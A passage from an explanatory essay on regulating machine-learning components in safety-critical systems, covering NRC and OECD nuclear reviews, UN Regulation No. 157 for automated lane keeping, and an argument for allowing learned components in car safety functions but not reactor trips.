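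In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its rules were adequate for AI. In October 2024 it reported that its regulations and more than 500 guides were generally sufficient, though some areas might need clearer guidance. The rules can therefore apply to a learned controller, even if nobody yet knows how to satisfy them. In early 2025 Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, said the difficult part was verifying qualities such as explainability, and that there were few agreed standards, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*. The agency was still deciding whether to write one central guide. Its later work with France and Germany concerns software that helps regulators analyse written event reports, rather than controllers.

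The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency went further in an exercise where regulators, plant owners and AI developers considered an imaginary plant that used AI to spot unusual readings. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the participants recommended tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. For plants using AI to justify running closer to their limits, they wanted several different barriers behind the AI, and possibly a physics model or fixed rules to check its output. They also concluded that being able to explain an AI's answer isn't enough when the consequences are serious.

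Since 2021, UN Regulation No. 157 has set rules for systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The rules are binding in the countries that apply the regulation, which do not include the United States. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a stop. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. UN negotiators have since drafted broader rules for driverless cars, which rely more on the manufacturer's evidence that the car is safe and on monitoring it in service.

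| Rule or guidance | Limits on behaviour | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| EU machinery law, from January 2027 | Required, with specific rules for machines that keep learning | Required, with outside assessment of some learned safety components |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Required | Required |
| US reactor rules | Required for the plant, with none specific to learned controllers | Required, but with few agreed standards for AI |
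| European and US aviation documents of 2024 | Recommended | Recommended |
| Nuclear Energy Agency exercise | Recommended | Recommended |

None of these clearly requires a company to stop its whole fleet after a new kind of incident. California did make Waymo's whole fleet stop driving on freeways, but only after the company had tried its own corrections.

### Should learned components perform safety functions?

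Many nuclear engineers would keep learned components out of safety functions. Their best argument is that nobody can show that a network meets a failure rate near one in a million in conditions its designers didn't foresee. They can also point out that simpler systems, such as Auto GCAS or Alhazmi's table of scripted responses, often suffice.

Their opponents reply that people also die when learned components are left out. Their best evidence comes from driving. At the rates Waymo reports, human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes than its cars did over the same 271 million miles. The difference is still about 510 without the correction for crashes missing from police records. A driverless car can't achieve this without using learned components for safety, because it must detect pedestrians and no simple formula can do that from a camera image. If a regulator had first demanded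 proof of a one-in-a-million failure rate, those miles would have been driven by people, who fail far more often.

Both arguments are sound for the machines their supporters have in mind, but those machines differ in what the learned component replaces. Human drivers crash often enough for a company to measure an improvement within a few years. A reactor trip fails so rarely that a learned replacement could be ten times worse without anyone finding out for decades. So it makes sense to allow learned components in the safety functions of cars, with strict limits on where they drive, and to refuse them as replacements for reactor trips. The crash record doesn't excuse Waymo's cars driving into closed lanes, because the company could keep nearly all of the benefit on city streets while it fixed the fault.

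Designers can sometimes avoid the choice by adding a learned component that can only stop the machine. Suppose a light beam around a robot fails to detect 10% of the people who step too close, and a learned camera system misses 5%. If either can stop the robot and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.5%. Designers don't have to prove that the camera system is almost perfectly reliable, because the beam still works as before when the camera misses someone. This holds only if stopping is safe and the owner doesn't remove the beam because the camera seems to make it unnecessary.
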